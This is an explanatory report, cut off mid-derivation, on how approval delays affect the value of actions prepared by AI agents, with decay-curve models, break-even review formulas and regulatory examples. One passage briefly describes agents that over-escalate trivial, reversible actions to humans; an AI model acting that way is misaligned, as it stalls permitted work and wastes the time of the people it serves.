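# Approval delay and the value of time-sensitive actions in AI-driven operations

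## What is control delay, and what value is at stake?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It can send a message, place an order, move money or change a program. Many organisations let an agent prepare an action but require a person to authorise it before the agent carries it out. Control delay is the time between the action being ready and its authorisation, including both the wait for a reviewer and the review itself.

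Whether that delay matters depends on the action. A reminder about next month's meeting loses no value if it waits an afternoon. A price quotation for a customer who is asking several suppliers at once may lose half its value in an hour, and an order for raw materials may gain value if a new forecast arrives before the buyer commits. Review also adds value by stopping some bad actions, so the net effect of requiring approval has to be measured. Most of the evidence comes from settings where people, not AI systems, made the proposals.

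### From event to action

Suppose a customer asks a supplier for a price. The supplier's system detects the request, and an AI agent works out a quotation. The quotation waits until a reviewer turns to it, the reviewer reads it and decides, and the system sends it. Control delay is the time the quotation waits for the reviewer plus the time the reviewer spends reading it.

It helps to separate the time a decision waits for a reviewer from the time the review itself takes. *Why am I Waiting?* (Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues, 2022), a study of ordinary business processes, observed that waiting often arises where a case passes from one activity to the next. A reviewer who needs two minutes to read a quotation may still hold it up for an hour because she is in a meeting, and a better reading screen would do little to shorten that wait.

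Similar breakdowns predate AI agents. *From Real-Time BI to the Real-Time Enterprise* (Polites, 2006) discusses business intelligence systems, which collect and analyse a firm's data. It splits the time from event to action into data latency (capturing the information), analysis latency (turning it into a result and getting it to the right people), decision latency and action latency. Approval is not a separate stage, because one person or group understands the situation, decides and starts the action. With an AI agent, deciding and approving become separate stages, because the system decides and a person with authority then has to agree.

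Suppose an employee takes an hour to reach a decision and a manager takes another hour to approve it. Leaving aside detection and execution, approval makes up half of the total response time. If an AI system reaches the same decision in ten seconds but approval still takes an hour, the total falls to an hour and ten seconds, and approval makes up 99.7% of it. The firm has nearly halved its response time, but a faster model could save at most ten more seconds.

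Ten seconds is a reasonable estimate for a short task. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts a single agent action at roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds. Its automated policy check takes only microseconds, so software checks add almost no delay. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, the median work step lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest ran past 45 minutes. If a job takes 45 minutes and then waits an hour for approval, the wait is 57% of the total time.

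Anthropic also studied its own staff and found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. That input includes instructions and feedback as well as approvals, so waiting for approval took up at most that share. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reported that the researchers call human attention the new bottleneck. Idle time may not reduce the value of an agent's work, though, for example if the agent is waiting overnight for its next routine job.

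Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, offer a formal measure, time-to-authorised-action. Their clock starts earlier than control delay does, when somebody sets the task. Call that moment s0, and let t* be the earliest moment at which the agent has an authorised action available. Then

T = t* − s0.

An action counts as authorised if a person has approved it or if it is in the "delegation envelope", a set of actions that the organisation has cleared in advance. Actions in the envelope have zero control delay.

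Armesto and Kolb warn against computing T by adding up the time for each stage, because the stages overlap. An agent may gather evidence and search for a solution in the same step, a reviewer's question may invalidate earlier reasoning, and an escalation may end the episode. If a reviewer spends thirty minutes on a proposal and the agent rechecks its prices during twenty of them, the stages sum to fifty minutes but only thirty have elapsed. Armesto and Kolb recommend logging the start and finish of every event and treating each stage's total as a measure of the work involved, not as a share of elapsed time. The sum is close to T only where one stage strictly follows another. Polites had reached a similar view of organisations, where work loops back between stages and the overall delay may be easier to measure than its parts.

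T is measured up to the first authorised action, regardless of that action's value. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent has to rebook a trip because a vendor has moved a meeting. The agent may place a hold on a fare by itself, so T can be very short while the ticket purchase still waits for a person. Control delay, by contrast, is measured for one particular action, here the purchase. Armesto and Kolb's paper is conceptual and reports no data, and both men are executives of a company that develops agent software.

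### What the action is worth while it waits

Realised value is what an action yields when it happens, rather than what it would have yielded immediately. The decay curve, V(t), gives that value for each delay t. Practitioners have long sketched such curves; Datalere, for example, illustrates a "value-time curve" from a business event to the response, but doesn't measure one. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) uses a stricter notion, the expected cost of delayed action, which is the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action later. Because the best action may change during the wait, a firm that can switch loses less than one that sticks to its first plan.

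Many actions lose little value when delayed. Polites cites an analyst's 2004 estimate that only about 5% of business processes are critical enough to warrant real-time or near-real-time processing. The estimate is old and concerned data systems, but it is a useful check on the assumption that acting faster always adds value.

The curve also depends on the default state, meaning what happens while the action waits. A customer may simply go without a quotation, or a faulty program may keep running and doing more damage until someone approves the repair. A holding measure can flatten the curve. In the rebooking case, the fare hold keeps the seat available while a manager decides, and the agent has to release it if the escalation fails. But the agent is allowed to use only airline data less than fifteen minutes old, so it could have to check again if approval takes longer.

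In the quotation example, which is invented along with its figures, an AI agent drafts price quotations. Ignoring errors, each quotation is worth $200 to the firm if sent immediately. This value has a half-life of 60 minutes, so $100 remains after one hour and $50 after two. Three per cent of the quotations are wrong, and each wrong one sent costs the firm $2,000. If nobody checks the quotations, errors cost an average of $60 per quotation.

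On these figures a faster decision makes the same approval dearer. If an employee spends the first hour drafting, the value has already dropped to $100 when approval begins, and an hour of approval takes away another $50. If the AI agent drafts in ten seconds, approval begins with nearly the full $200 at stake and the same hour takes away about $100. The firm is still better off, since it ends with about $100 instead of $50. But the approval step now accounts for almost the whole loss. (This relies on value falling fastest at the start, which other curves need not do.)

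Delaying an action is different from refusing it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI in large organisations, allows a policy check three results: Allow, Deny and Approve. Despite its name, Approve suspends the action until a person decides. Denying a sound quotation costs the firm the whole $200, however quickly the denial comes, while suspending it for an hour and then approving it costs $100. If the customer signs elsewhere before the approval arrives, the delay also costs the whole $200.

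Some delayed sales are only postponed. If the customer waits and buys the next day, the firm gets the same money a day later, and at 5% annual interest, a day's delay on $1,000 costs about 14 cents. If the customer buys from a rival, the firm loses the sale. A firm that counts every sale still missing after an hour as lost will overstate the cost of delay, perhaps by a lot. To measure that cost accurately, the firm has to track customers long enough to see who comes back.

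A sale that the firm loses for good may be a much smaller loss to society. If a rival fills the order, society loses only to the extent that the rival's offer is worse or costs more to supply. Delay can also protect people outside the firm. Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Latency*, model an insurer that could learn of a policyholder's worsening health in real time and reprice or cancel the cover just when the policyholder needs it. Older information makes this harder for the insurer. They study the age of information, not approval, and they support delay only as a second-best remedy for cases where nobody can restrict the repricing directly. Where a law can restrict it, fresh information combined with the law does at least as well.

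### Where the approval sits

A firm can require approval before every action, review actions afterwards, or require prior approval only above a threshold. In the quotation example, prior approval makes every customer wait. If the firm reviews quotations afterwards, the control delay is zero, but a customer may accept a wrong price before anyone checks it. A threshold of, say, $10,000 per order would delay only orders above that amount.

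The rules for American brokerage firms, set by the industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, contain all of these. With some exceptions, the current rule, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, requires a qualified supervisor at the firm to approve a written message before use if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages to 25 or fewer need supervision and review, but not prior approval. In July 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed to drop the blanket requirement and let each firm decide, under written procedures, which categories of message need approval first. A firm would weigh factors such as the complexity of the product and the qualifications of whoever prepared the message. FINRA argues, among other things, that the speed and volume of AI-generated messages make the present rule harder to apply.

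Besides approving messages internally, firms file some of them with FINRA staff for review. In 2025 the staff took an average of 17 business days to review messages filed before use and 15 to review messages already in use. Only the reviews before use caused delay, since the other messages were already in use.

FINRA wants to let firms file fund advertisements with self-published performance rankings within ten business days after use, instead of before. Firms would gain the 17 days, but some investors could act on a misleading claim before FINRA's staff find it. FINRA considers that risk low, partly because about 13% of such filings from 2023 to 2025 (176 of 1,315) broke its standards, compared with 24% of all filings made before use. But that rate doesn't measure how much an investor loses by relying on a misleading ranking, and the loss doesn't appear in the firm's accounts.

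*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives AI agents an explicit threshold rule: ask a person if the estimated chance of success is below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent's spending limit. The rebooking agent, for example, may act alone on a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. An agent that escalates trivial, reversible actions brings back the delay for no benefit, which Armesto and Kolb call over-escalation. Conversely, a rule that checks one step at a time can let through forbidden combinations. For example, an organisation may let a user draft a payment instruction and approve payments, but not in the same workflow.

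*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of agent "loops", the specifications under which agents work through a task, and found that 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live systems. Users seem to require approval less often as they gain experience. The Decoder reported that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with some 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, which is consistent with a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

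Firms may be going the other way. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% either allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The figure combines current practice with plans, and a 19-point drop in one month raises some doubt about how stable the survey's results are.

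A firm's staff may also follow a different arrangement from the one in its policy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if reviewers approve everything without checking it, the agent in effect has more autonomy than it was configured to have. The paper therefore lists approval latency, along with the rates at which reviewers edit and reject proposals, among the evidence that people really review the agent's work. For example, a control delay of two seconds on a ten-page contract would suggest that nobody read it.

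## Why does an action lose value while it waits?

The quotation example assumes that a quotation loses half its value every hour. Whether a real action follows that curve depends on what happens during the wait. A customer may leave, a deadline may pass, damage may build up, the facts behind the action may change, or other people may be unable to start their work. These causes produce curves of different shapes, and several can affect the same action. The shape determines whether the action loses more value in the first ten minutes of waiting than in the last ten.

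### The other party leaves

Someone selling a used bicycle gets a message from a buyer who is also writing to other sellers. While the reply waits, the buyer may settle on another bicycle. Suppose the chance of this is the same in every minute, however long the buyer has already waited. Call that chance r per minute, and let S(t) be the probability that the buyer is still available after t minutes. In a very short further time dt, a buyer who is still available leaves with probability r dt, so

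S(t + dt) = S(t)(1 − r dt).

S therefore falls at the rate r × S(t). The function that starts at 1 and always falls in proportion to its own size is exp(−rt). If the sale is worth V(0) whenever it happens and nothing once the buyer has gone, its average value after a delay t is

V(t) = V(0) exp(−rt).

Half the value is left when exp(−rt) equals one half, at t = 0.693/r. In the quotation example the half-life is 60 minutes, so r is about 0.0116 per minute, and just over 1% of the customers still waiting leave each minute. The first minute of delay costs about $2.30 per quotation. The cost per minute falls to $1.15 after one hour and 29 cents after three.

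The smooth curve is an average over many quotations. Each one is worth $200 until the customer signs elsewhere, and then it is worth nothing. More rivals make the curve steeper because each one independently adds to the chance of losing the customer. If one rival produces a half-life of 60 minutes, three equally active rivals produce a half-life of 20 minutes.

The exponential curve's weakness is its assumption that a customer who is still waiting is as likely to leave in one hour as in any other. A customer who expects an answer by noon may wait until noon and then leave, and some customers will buy however late the quotation comes. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, a 1991 paper by Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), uses the exponential curve for medical emergencies but lets the decision maker set a minimum value or join different curves end to end. If a fifth of the customers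 in the quotation example would never leave, the curve becomes 40 + 160 exp(−rt). The average value after an hour's delay is then $120 instead of $100, and it never falls below $40.

### A deadline passes

A bid in an auction that closes at five o'clock is worth as much at 4:59 as it was at noon, but at 5:01 it is worth nothing. Here V(t) stays at V(0) until the deadline and then drops to zero, so waiting does no harm unless it makes the action miss the deadline.

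*Time-Critical Action*, a 1997 paper by Horvitz and Seiver (2013), distinguishes three general forms of delay cost. In the urgency form, the cost rises steadily with time, as it does for the impatient buyer. In the deadline form, the cost is zero or negligible until some moment and then significant. In the uncertain deadline form, the decision maker has only a probability distribution for when the deadline will fall.

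When a landlord will sign with one of several applicants this afternoon, the others face an uncertain deadline. An application's average value after a delay t is V(0) multiplied by the probability that the deadline has not yet passed. If the landlord is equally likely to sign at any moment between 30 and 90 minutes from now, the application keeps its full value for 30 minutes, then its average value falls in a straight line to half at 60 minutes and zero at 90. The application loses all its value at the moment the landlord signs, but its average value falls gradually because that moment is uncertain. The decline is exponential in the special case where a deadline that hasn't yet passed has the same chance of arriving in each minute.

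Which approval process is better can depend on whether an action's value follows a step or an exponential curve. Suppose one review team always takes 30 minutes. Another takes 10 minutes nine times out of ten and 210 minutes the tenth time, which also averages 30. If a $200 action has a deadline in an hour, the steady team loses nothing and the erratic team loses $20 on average. If the action instead halves in value every hour, the steady team keeps about $141 and the erratic team averages about $162, because its usual 20-minute lead more than makes up for the occasional long delay. A firm that tracks only its average control delay would rate the two teams as equal.

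Many actions keep some value after their deadline passes. A lecture from TU Dresden's *Real-Time Scheduling* (2025) calls a deadline soft if a late result is still useful, firm if a late result is useless, and hard if missing the deadline could be catastrophic. Rutgers' *Real-Time Process Scheduling* gives the example of video, where a new frame is due every 33.3 milliseconds. A viewer probably won't notice a frame 5 milliseconds late, but a frame 40 milliseconds late has no value because the next one is already due.

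Engineers of real-time computing systems, where the timing of a result matters as well as its correctness, express all these cases with a time/utility function. It assigns a value to every possible completion time, much as the decay curve does for every delay. According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, the computer scientist E. Douglas Jensen devised it in 1975 to schedule the work of a missile-defence radar in North Dakota. His team's simulations at Honeywell indicated a significant gain in cost-effectiveness, but the results are still classified, and the missile system shut down in 1976 before the radar could use the method. Jensen, Locke and Tokuda (1985) later brought the idea to a wider audience, as "time/value functions", in *A Time-Driven Scheduling Model for Real-Time Operating Systems*.

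An ordinary deadline is the simplest such function, with a value of 1 up to the deadline and 0 after it. *Time/Utility Functions*, an online introduction, also allows positive or negative values after the deadline. It gives the example of collecting a child from school, where the value of arriving starts to fall at some point and may turn negative after the deadline. An action that waits too long for approval can also have negative value. If an AI agent drafts an email announcing a one-day sale and a manager approves it the next morning, after the sale has ended, sending it is worse than doing nothing, so such an action needs an expiry time as well as an approver.

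A deadline also doesn't indicate how much is at stake. Jensen objects that scheduling rules such as "meet all deadlines" don't account for differences in value between activities. If a $50 action and a $5,000 action are both due at five and the reviewer has time for only one, either choice scores the same under a rule that counts missed deadlines.

### Damage builds up

When a pipe leaks, the water ruins more of the floor every hour until someone closes the valve. Closing the valve can only prevent damage that hasn't happened yet, so it becomes less valuable as the water spreads.

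In the simplest case, damage builds up at a steady rate. Suppose a faulty program sends ten wrong invoices an hour and each costs $15 to correct. Every hour the repair waits for approval costs $150, whether it is the first hour or the sixth. Horvitz and Rutledge wrote this as a straight line, u(t) = u(0) − ct, which stops when the remaining value reaches zero. For patients, they measured the rate of loss, c, in micromorts per second. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death.

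Other damage speeds up over time. A fire spreads faster as it grows, and a data error does more harm as more departments copy it. Suppose a fault causes damage at a rate that starts at zero and rises by $100 an hour every hour. The total damage after t hours is 50t² dollars. Waiting an hour for approval costs $50 if the fault has just started, but $350 if it has already been running for three hours.

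With damage of this kind, unlike steady damage, the cost of waiting depends on when the fault began, which the firm often doesn't know. Horvitz and Seiver therefore average over the possible starting times. If the fault is equally likely to be new or three hours old, the next hour of waiting costs $200 on average.

They developed these ideas partly from work on a decision aid for NASA's Mission Control Center. One of their examples is a propellant failure that changes the mixture of fuel and oxidiser in a spacecraft's engine, making the exhaust hotter until it can destroy key components. Damage here accumulates towards a threshold, and the curve may look more like the one for an uncertain deadline than a straight line.

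A holding measure can slow the damage, but it takes time itself. Paramedics face this choice when deciding whether to treat a patient at the roadside or drive straight to the hospital. Horvitz and Seiver convert both effects into minutes, subtracting the minutes of harm that the treatment offsets and adding the minutes it takes. If five minutes of treatment offset twelve minutes of bleeding, the patient arrives at the hospital seven minutes better off. A firm could do the same calculation before pausing a faulty program, though it would also have to count the correct invoices that the pause holds back.

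### The information goes stale

An action loses value while it waits because conditions change after it is chosen. A driver who plans a route at eight and sets off at nine may run into traffic that wasn't there at eight, even though the plan was right when the driver made it. A simple model gives the size of this loss.

Suppose the right price for a quotation changes every minute by a random step, up or down, that averages zero and doesn't depend on earlier steps. Mathematicians call this a random walk. After t minutes, the gap between the price in the draft and the right price is the sum of t steps:

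gap = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₜ.

Squaring the gap gives t squared steps plus products of different steps, such as 2s₁s₂. Because the steps are independent and average zero, those products also average zero. If σ² is the average squared step, the average squared gap is σ²t. Near the best price, profit changes little with a small error and much more with a large one, so it is reasonable to take the loss as k times the squared gap. Then

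expected loss = kσ²t.

The expected loss grows in proportion to the delay. If each step is $1, the typical gap is $5 after 25 minutes and $10 after 100 minutes. The loss depends on the square of the gap, so when the gap doubles, the expected loss quadruples, from $10 to $40 with k at 0.4.

The loss follows a different curve under other assumptions. If it is proportional to the gap itself, it grows with the square root of the delay, so it rises fastest in the first minutes. If prices tend to return to a normal level, the gap eventually stops widening and the loss levels off. Anyone using the straight-line result should therefore check how the quantity actually moves.

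Unlike most losses from delay, staleness is easy to fix. The agent can remove nearly all of this loss by recalculating the price just before release. Rechecking does not bring back a customer who has left, reopen an auction or repair a floor. It can also undermine the approval. If the reviewer authorised a price of $212 and the recalculated price is $219, the firm must either send a price that nobody has approved or start the wait again. One solution is for the reviewer to approve a range, such as any price within 5% of the one on the screen.

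### Other work is held up

A building inspector has to pass the foundations before the crew can put up the walls. Suppose the crew has five workers who cost $40 an hour each, and two hours of other jobs to do in the meantime. The first two hours of waiting cost nothing. After that the firm pays $200 an hour for idle workers, so a five-hour wait costs $600. The value of starting the walls therefore stays flat for two hours, then falls at a steady rate. If plumbers arrive the next morning and cannot start either, it falls faster.

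When a waiting action holds up other work, most of the loss comes from the delay to that work. A team may need only a $5 software licence to start a $50,000 project, but a reviewer who sorts requests by price would leave the licence until last. The decay curve for such an action has to include the losses on everything that depends on it.

Computer scientists face a similar problem when several activities need exclusive use of the same resource. *A Utility Accrual Scheduling Algorithm for Real-Time Activities*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, presents a method for ordering these activities on a single processor, with time/utility functions of any shape. An earlier algorithm by Raymond Clark, one of Jensen's doctoral students, accounted for dependencies between tasks. According to the *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, it outperformed Locke's algorithm in most cases,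 but it worked only with certain deadline-type functions and needed to know the tasks' timing in advance. The history doesn't attribute this better performance to the handling of dependencies in particular.

### Do valuable actions lose more?

Suppose a $200 quotation and a $2,000 quotation both wait an hour. Economists have two standard ways to model the loss. With an additive delay cost, each hour takes away a fixed amount c, whatever the action is worth:

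V(t) = V(0) − ct.

With a multiplicative delay cost, each hour takes away a share of the value, so that

V(t) = V(0) × f(t),

where f(t) is the fraction left after a delay t. If c is $100 an hour, both quotations lose $100. If both instead have a half-life of one hour, the small one loses $100 and the large one loses $1,000.

*The Arithmetic of Discounting* says that all popular models of how people value a delayed good are multiplicative, and attributes this to the way banks charge interest. A bank that pays 5% on $100 also pays 5% on $10,000, so the proportional discount doesn't depend on the sum.

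*Priority Pricing in Queues with a Continuous Distribution of Customer Valuations* (Doroudi, Akan and colleagues, 2013) also uses the multiplicative form, in a model of a firm that sells places in a queue. A customer who values the service at v loses αv for each unit of time spent waiting, where α is the same for everyone. After an expected wait T, the service is worth v(1 − αT) to that customer, before the price. Customers who value the service more therefore gain more from a shorter wait, and the firm can charge them for it. In the model, selling priority typically brings in 2% to 20% more revenue than the best single price.

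These figures are calculated, not measured from real customers. Doroudi and colleagues assume a proportional cost to keep the mathematics manageable. That assumption may fail in practice, because large buyers often take longer to decide. If the $2,000 quotation has a half-life of ten hours instead of one, an hour's wait costs about $134, not much more than the $100 lost on the small quotation.

The cause of a loss is a better basis than habit for choosing whether to model it as multiplicative or additive. When a customer leaves, the firm loses the whole sale, so the loss is multiplicative. When a crew stands idle waiting for an inspection, its wages are the same whatever the inspection is worth, so the loss is additive. A building contract that may go to a rival while a crew waits involves both kinds of loss, and its curve is V(0) × f(t) − ct.

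If an hour's delay takes the same percentage off the value of large and small orders, a rule that requires approval only above a certain value delays the orders that lose the most money per hour. The rule may still be right, because mistakes on large orders may also cost more.

### Different rates behind one average

The value of acting can fall at very different rates in cases that look similar. Horvitz and Rutledge tested this with Protos, an experimental program that decided how long to keep analysing a medical case before recommending a treatment. In one case, a patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart, and Protos had to choose between treatments for heart failure and for loss of blood volume. The treatments conflict, and the wrong one could threaten the patient's life.

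With the standard figures, the value of correctly treating heart failure fell as exp(−0.001t), with t in seconds, halving about every eleven and a half minutes. Protos analysed the case for 115 seconds, until it had established that treating heart failure was the better choice. Horvitz and Rutledge then changed the case so that the patient had lower blood pressure, and the decay rate rose to 0.008, a half-life of 87 seconds. Protos now recommended the same treatment after 30 seconds, before it had established which choice was better. At the higher rate, the treatment would have kept about 79% of its value after 30 seconds, but only about 40% after 115 seconds.

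A higher decay rate sometimes lengthened the analysis instead of shortening it, because the probability at which the best treatment changed kept shifting while the program ran. The curves were also based on judgement rather than patient records, and Rutledge supplied the emergency-medicine expertise himself. A firm that asks its sales staff how fast quotations lose value would also get estimates based on judgement, which are a useful start but need checking against what customers do.

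Records have a trap of their own when they combine fast and slow cases. Suppose half of a firm's customers have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 10 hours. Every customer's quotation has the same initial value. The average share of value left after t minutes is

0.5 × 2^(−t/10) + 0.5 × 2^(−t/600).

After 10 minutes, the fast-decaying half has 50% of its value left and the slow-decaying half almost 99%, for an average of about 74%. After an hour, the fast-decaying half has under 2% left and the slow-decaying half about 93%, for an average of about 47%.

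| Delay | Impatient customers | Patient customers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 99% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 93% | 47% |
| 10 hours | almost 0% | 50% | 25% |

In the example, average value falls steeply at first and then declines slowly for a long time. It loses 3.5% per minute at the start, but only about 0.2% of what remains per minute after an hour. The rate drops because the impatient customers leave first, so nearly all of those who remain are patient. Each customer's patience stays the same throughout, although an analyst who saw only the averages could easily conclude that customers become more patient as they wait.

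Fitting one exponential curve to these data gives poor forecasts. A curve drawn through the 10-minute average has a half-life of about 23 minutes and predicts that 17% of the value will remain after an hour, but the true figure is 47%. The combined value falls by half after about 43 minutes, which is far from the half-life of either group.

The firm cannot tell from the averages alone whether a mixture is the cause, because a group of identical customers who each became less likely to leave as time passed could produce the same curve. To find out, it needs to separate customers by something known before the wait begins, such as whether they asked for delivery today or next month. If the curves for the two groups differ sharply, the firm can avoid most of the loss by speeding up approvals for the group that leaves sooner. In the example, a ten-minute wait costs $100 on an impatient customer's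 $200 quotation and about $2.30 on a patient customer's.

### Actions that barely decay

Some actions lose almost no value if they wait a few days, such as correcting a typing error in an old report, archiving last year's files or sending a tax return six weeks early. In real-time computing, such an action has a flat time/utility function. The function's height can still represent the action's importance, so a scheduler can rank the action against urgent work without inventing a deadline for it.

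An action can be very important and still lose little value by waiting. Horvitz and Seiver asked trauma experts how a patient's chance of survival changes with the delay before treatment, for several kinds of injury. Few injuries are more serious than a severe, permanent brain injury, but its outcome typically depends little on how quickly the patient is treated.

It can be hard to tell which kind of case one is facing. In one example, a model rated permanent brain injury as the most likely main problem in an unconscious motorcyclist. That diagnosis alone gave little reason to hurry, but the model also gave a probability of 0.1 to bleeding inside the skull, for which immediate transport would help. The expected loss from delay for this patient was therefore an average over several possible curves, and a one-in-ten chance of a steep curve was enough to make it large.

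## When does a review repay the delay it causes?

A review is worth the delay if the harm it prevents exceeds the value the action loses while it waits plus the cost of the reviewer's work. For a single action and a known delay, a firm can estimate all three amounts in dollars.

### What the delay costs

Suppose an online shop's checkout stops working. An AI agent estimates a 60% chance that a faulty software update is to blame and a 40% chance that the shop's payment supplier is down. Restoring the old software now is worth $1,000 if the update is to blame and nothing otherwise, so it is worth $600 on average. Switching to another supplier is worth $900 if the supplier is down, or $360 on average. The agent proposes restoring the old software.

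Approval takes an hour. By then staff have built other changes on top of the update, so restoring the old software is worth only $500 if the update is to blame, or $300 on average. Switching supplier would still be worth $850 if the supplier is down, because the outage would last for days. Its average value is $340, which now makes it the better action. The hour has cost the shop $600 − $340 = $260, and it would have cost $300 if the shop had stuck to the original proposal.

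This loss is the expected cost of delayed action (ECDA), which Horvitz and Seiver write as

ECDA = max_A Σ_j p(H_j | E) u(A, H_j, t₀) − max_A Σ_j p(H_j | E) u(A, H_j, t).

Here H_j is a possible cause, p(H_j | E) is its probability given the evidence E, and u(A, H_j, t) is the value of taking action A at time t if H_j is the true cause. The sum averages over the causes, "max" picks the best action, and t₀ is the present.

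The person who acts later may not choose the best action. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the shop's reviewer, unfamiliar with the problem, picks a remedy worth nothing. The later action is then worth 0.75 × $340 = $255 on average, and the delay costs $345. Horvitz and Seiver account for this with a second measure, the expected cost of delay and misdiagnosis (ECDA), which replaces the best later action with an average over the actions people might take. They describe the ECDA as an upper bound on the cost of delay, but this seems to be a mistake. A poor later choice can only add to the cost, so the ECDA is a lower bound.

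They also make u depend on the default state. If the shop takes orders by phone until someone approves the repair, the hour may cost $100 instead of $260.

An AI agent can also work while it waits for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. The agent can ask the manager and meanwhile do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as collecting suppliers' prices. The task is complete only when the agent has both the answer and the finished work, and each period until then adds a fixed penalty. If collecting the prices takes 15 minutes and the manager answers in 20, the question delays the purchase by only five minutes. An agent with plenty of other work may therefore do better to ask early, even if it might have found the answer by searching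 old orders. It can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Wang and colleagues assume that the manager's answers are always right, so their model accounts for the delay but not for the mistakes that a review might catch.

Horvitz and Seiver applied the ECDA to accident victims. They built an experimental system to help paramedics, who rarely have a trauma surgeon with them, decide who should go to hospital first. A paramedic enters the signs she can see, and a statistical model turns them into probabilities for the patient's main injury. The system combines these with the experts' survival curves to estimate how much each delay would harm that patient. Because the journey time is also uncertain, it averages the harm over the possible times for each route.

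The resulting order can differ from one based on severity. Suppose a half-hour wait would cut one patient's chance of survival from 40% to 38% and another's from 90% to 70%, and there is one ambulance. If it takes the first patient first, 1.10 patients survive on average, and if it takes the second first, 1.28 do. (These figures are invented. Horvitz and Seiver describe how the system works and give an example, but report no results for real patients.)

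### The break-even delay

The ECDA gives the cost of waiting, and a firm still has to set this against the errors that a review catches. Suppose an action is harmful with probability p, and costs the firm L if it is. A sound action is worth V(0) at once and V(D) after a delay D. Without review, the firm earns on average

(1 − p)V(0) − pL.

Now add a reviewer who costs c per action, stops a share d of the harmful actions (the catch rate) and lets every sound action through. The average becomes

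(1 − p)V(D) − p(1 − d)L − c.

Subtracting one from the other, review pays if

p × d × L > (1 − p)(V(0) − V(D)) + c.

The left side is the harm the review prevents. The right side is the value sound actions lose by waiting, plus the cost of the review. The break-even delay is the D at which the two sides are equal.

In the quotation example, 3% of quotations are wrong and each wrong one costs $2,000. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong quotations and each review costs $5. Without review, the firm earns 0.97 × $200 − 0.03 × $2,000 = $134 per quotation. An instant review would raise this to $177. If the review takes an hour, the firm earns only $80, so it would do better without review. The break-even delay is about 22 minutes.

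With a half-life h, the break-even delay is

D* = −h × log₂[1 − (p × d × L − c) / ((1 − p)V(0))].

Changing one figure at a time moves it a long way:

| Change to the quotation example | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| None | 22 minutes |
| A wrong quotation costs $1,000 | 9 minutes |
| A wrong quotation costs $4,000 | 55 minutes |
| 1% of quotations are wrong | 5 minutes |
| 6% of quotations are wrong | 57 minutes |
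| Half-life of 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Half-life of 10 hours | 3 hours 37 minutes |

If a wrong quotation costs more than about $8,300, review pays off no matter how long it takes, because even losing every sound quotation would cost only $194 on average. If fewer than about 0.3% of quotations are wrong, a $5 review doesn't pay off even if it is instant.

A better agent therefore makes slow approval harder to justify. If an upgrade cuts the error rate from 3% to 1%, the break-even delay drops from 22 minutes to 5, so a 15-minute approval step that was worth the delay before the upgrade now loses money. This assumes that the remaining errors are no costlier and no harder to spot than the ones the upgrade removed, an assumption the firm would have to check.

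A firm that knows its delays better than its losses can solve the same equation for L. In the quotation example, an hour's review is worthwhile only if a wrong quotation costs more than $4,250. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a similar figure, the break-even defect cost, to judge AI tools. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

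Reviewers also refuse sound actions. If they refuse a share w of them, and each refusal loses the whole value, the condition becomes

p × d × L > (1 − p)(V(0) − (1 − w)V(D)) + c.

If reviewers refuse 5% of sound quotations (w = 5%), the break-even delay falls from 22 minutes to 17, and at 10% it falls to under 13. A reviewer who refuses more than 22% does more harm than good even if the review causes no delay. A firm that records only the errors its reviewers catch won't notice this harm, because customers don't complain about quotations they never received.

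Some simplifications matter less. The rule above treats a quotation that the reviewer stops as worth nothing. If she can correct it and send it, the break-even delay rises to about 24 minutes. The rule also counts the full $2,000 loss for every wrong quotation that gets through. But a customer who has already signed elsewhere can't accept a wrong price, so the delay prevents some of these losses. Adjusting for this alone gives a break-even delay of about 23 minutes.

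It matters much more whether a rejection stops the action. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an advisory review can record a rejection while leaving the agent able to go ahead. The catch rate is then zero, however good the reviewer is. L should also include harm to people outside the firm. Because the rule uses averages, it is unsuitable for errors so large that a single one would destroy the firm.

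### How long should a review last?

A reviewer doesn't reach a catch rate of 80% the moment she opens the quotation. Suppose that after t minutes of checking she has caught a share

d(t) = 0.8(1 − exp(−kt)),

and that she gets halfway to the maximum in three minutes, so k = 0.693/3 = 0.231 per minute. She catches 40% of errors in three minutes, 60% in six and 70% in nine. She never passes 80%, because some errors don't show in the document.

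If she starts as soon as the quotation is ready, the checking time is the whole control delay. Another minute is worth spending as long as it prevents more harm than it costs in lost value. With r as the decay rate, 0.0116 per minute, the best stopping point is where the two are equal:

48k × exp(−kt) = 194r × exp(−rt).

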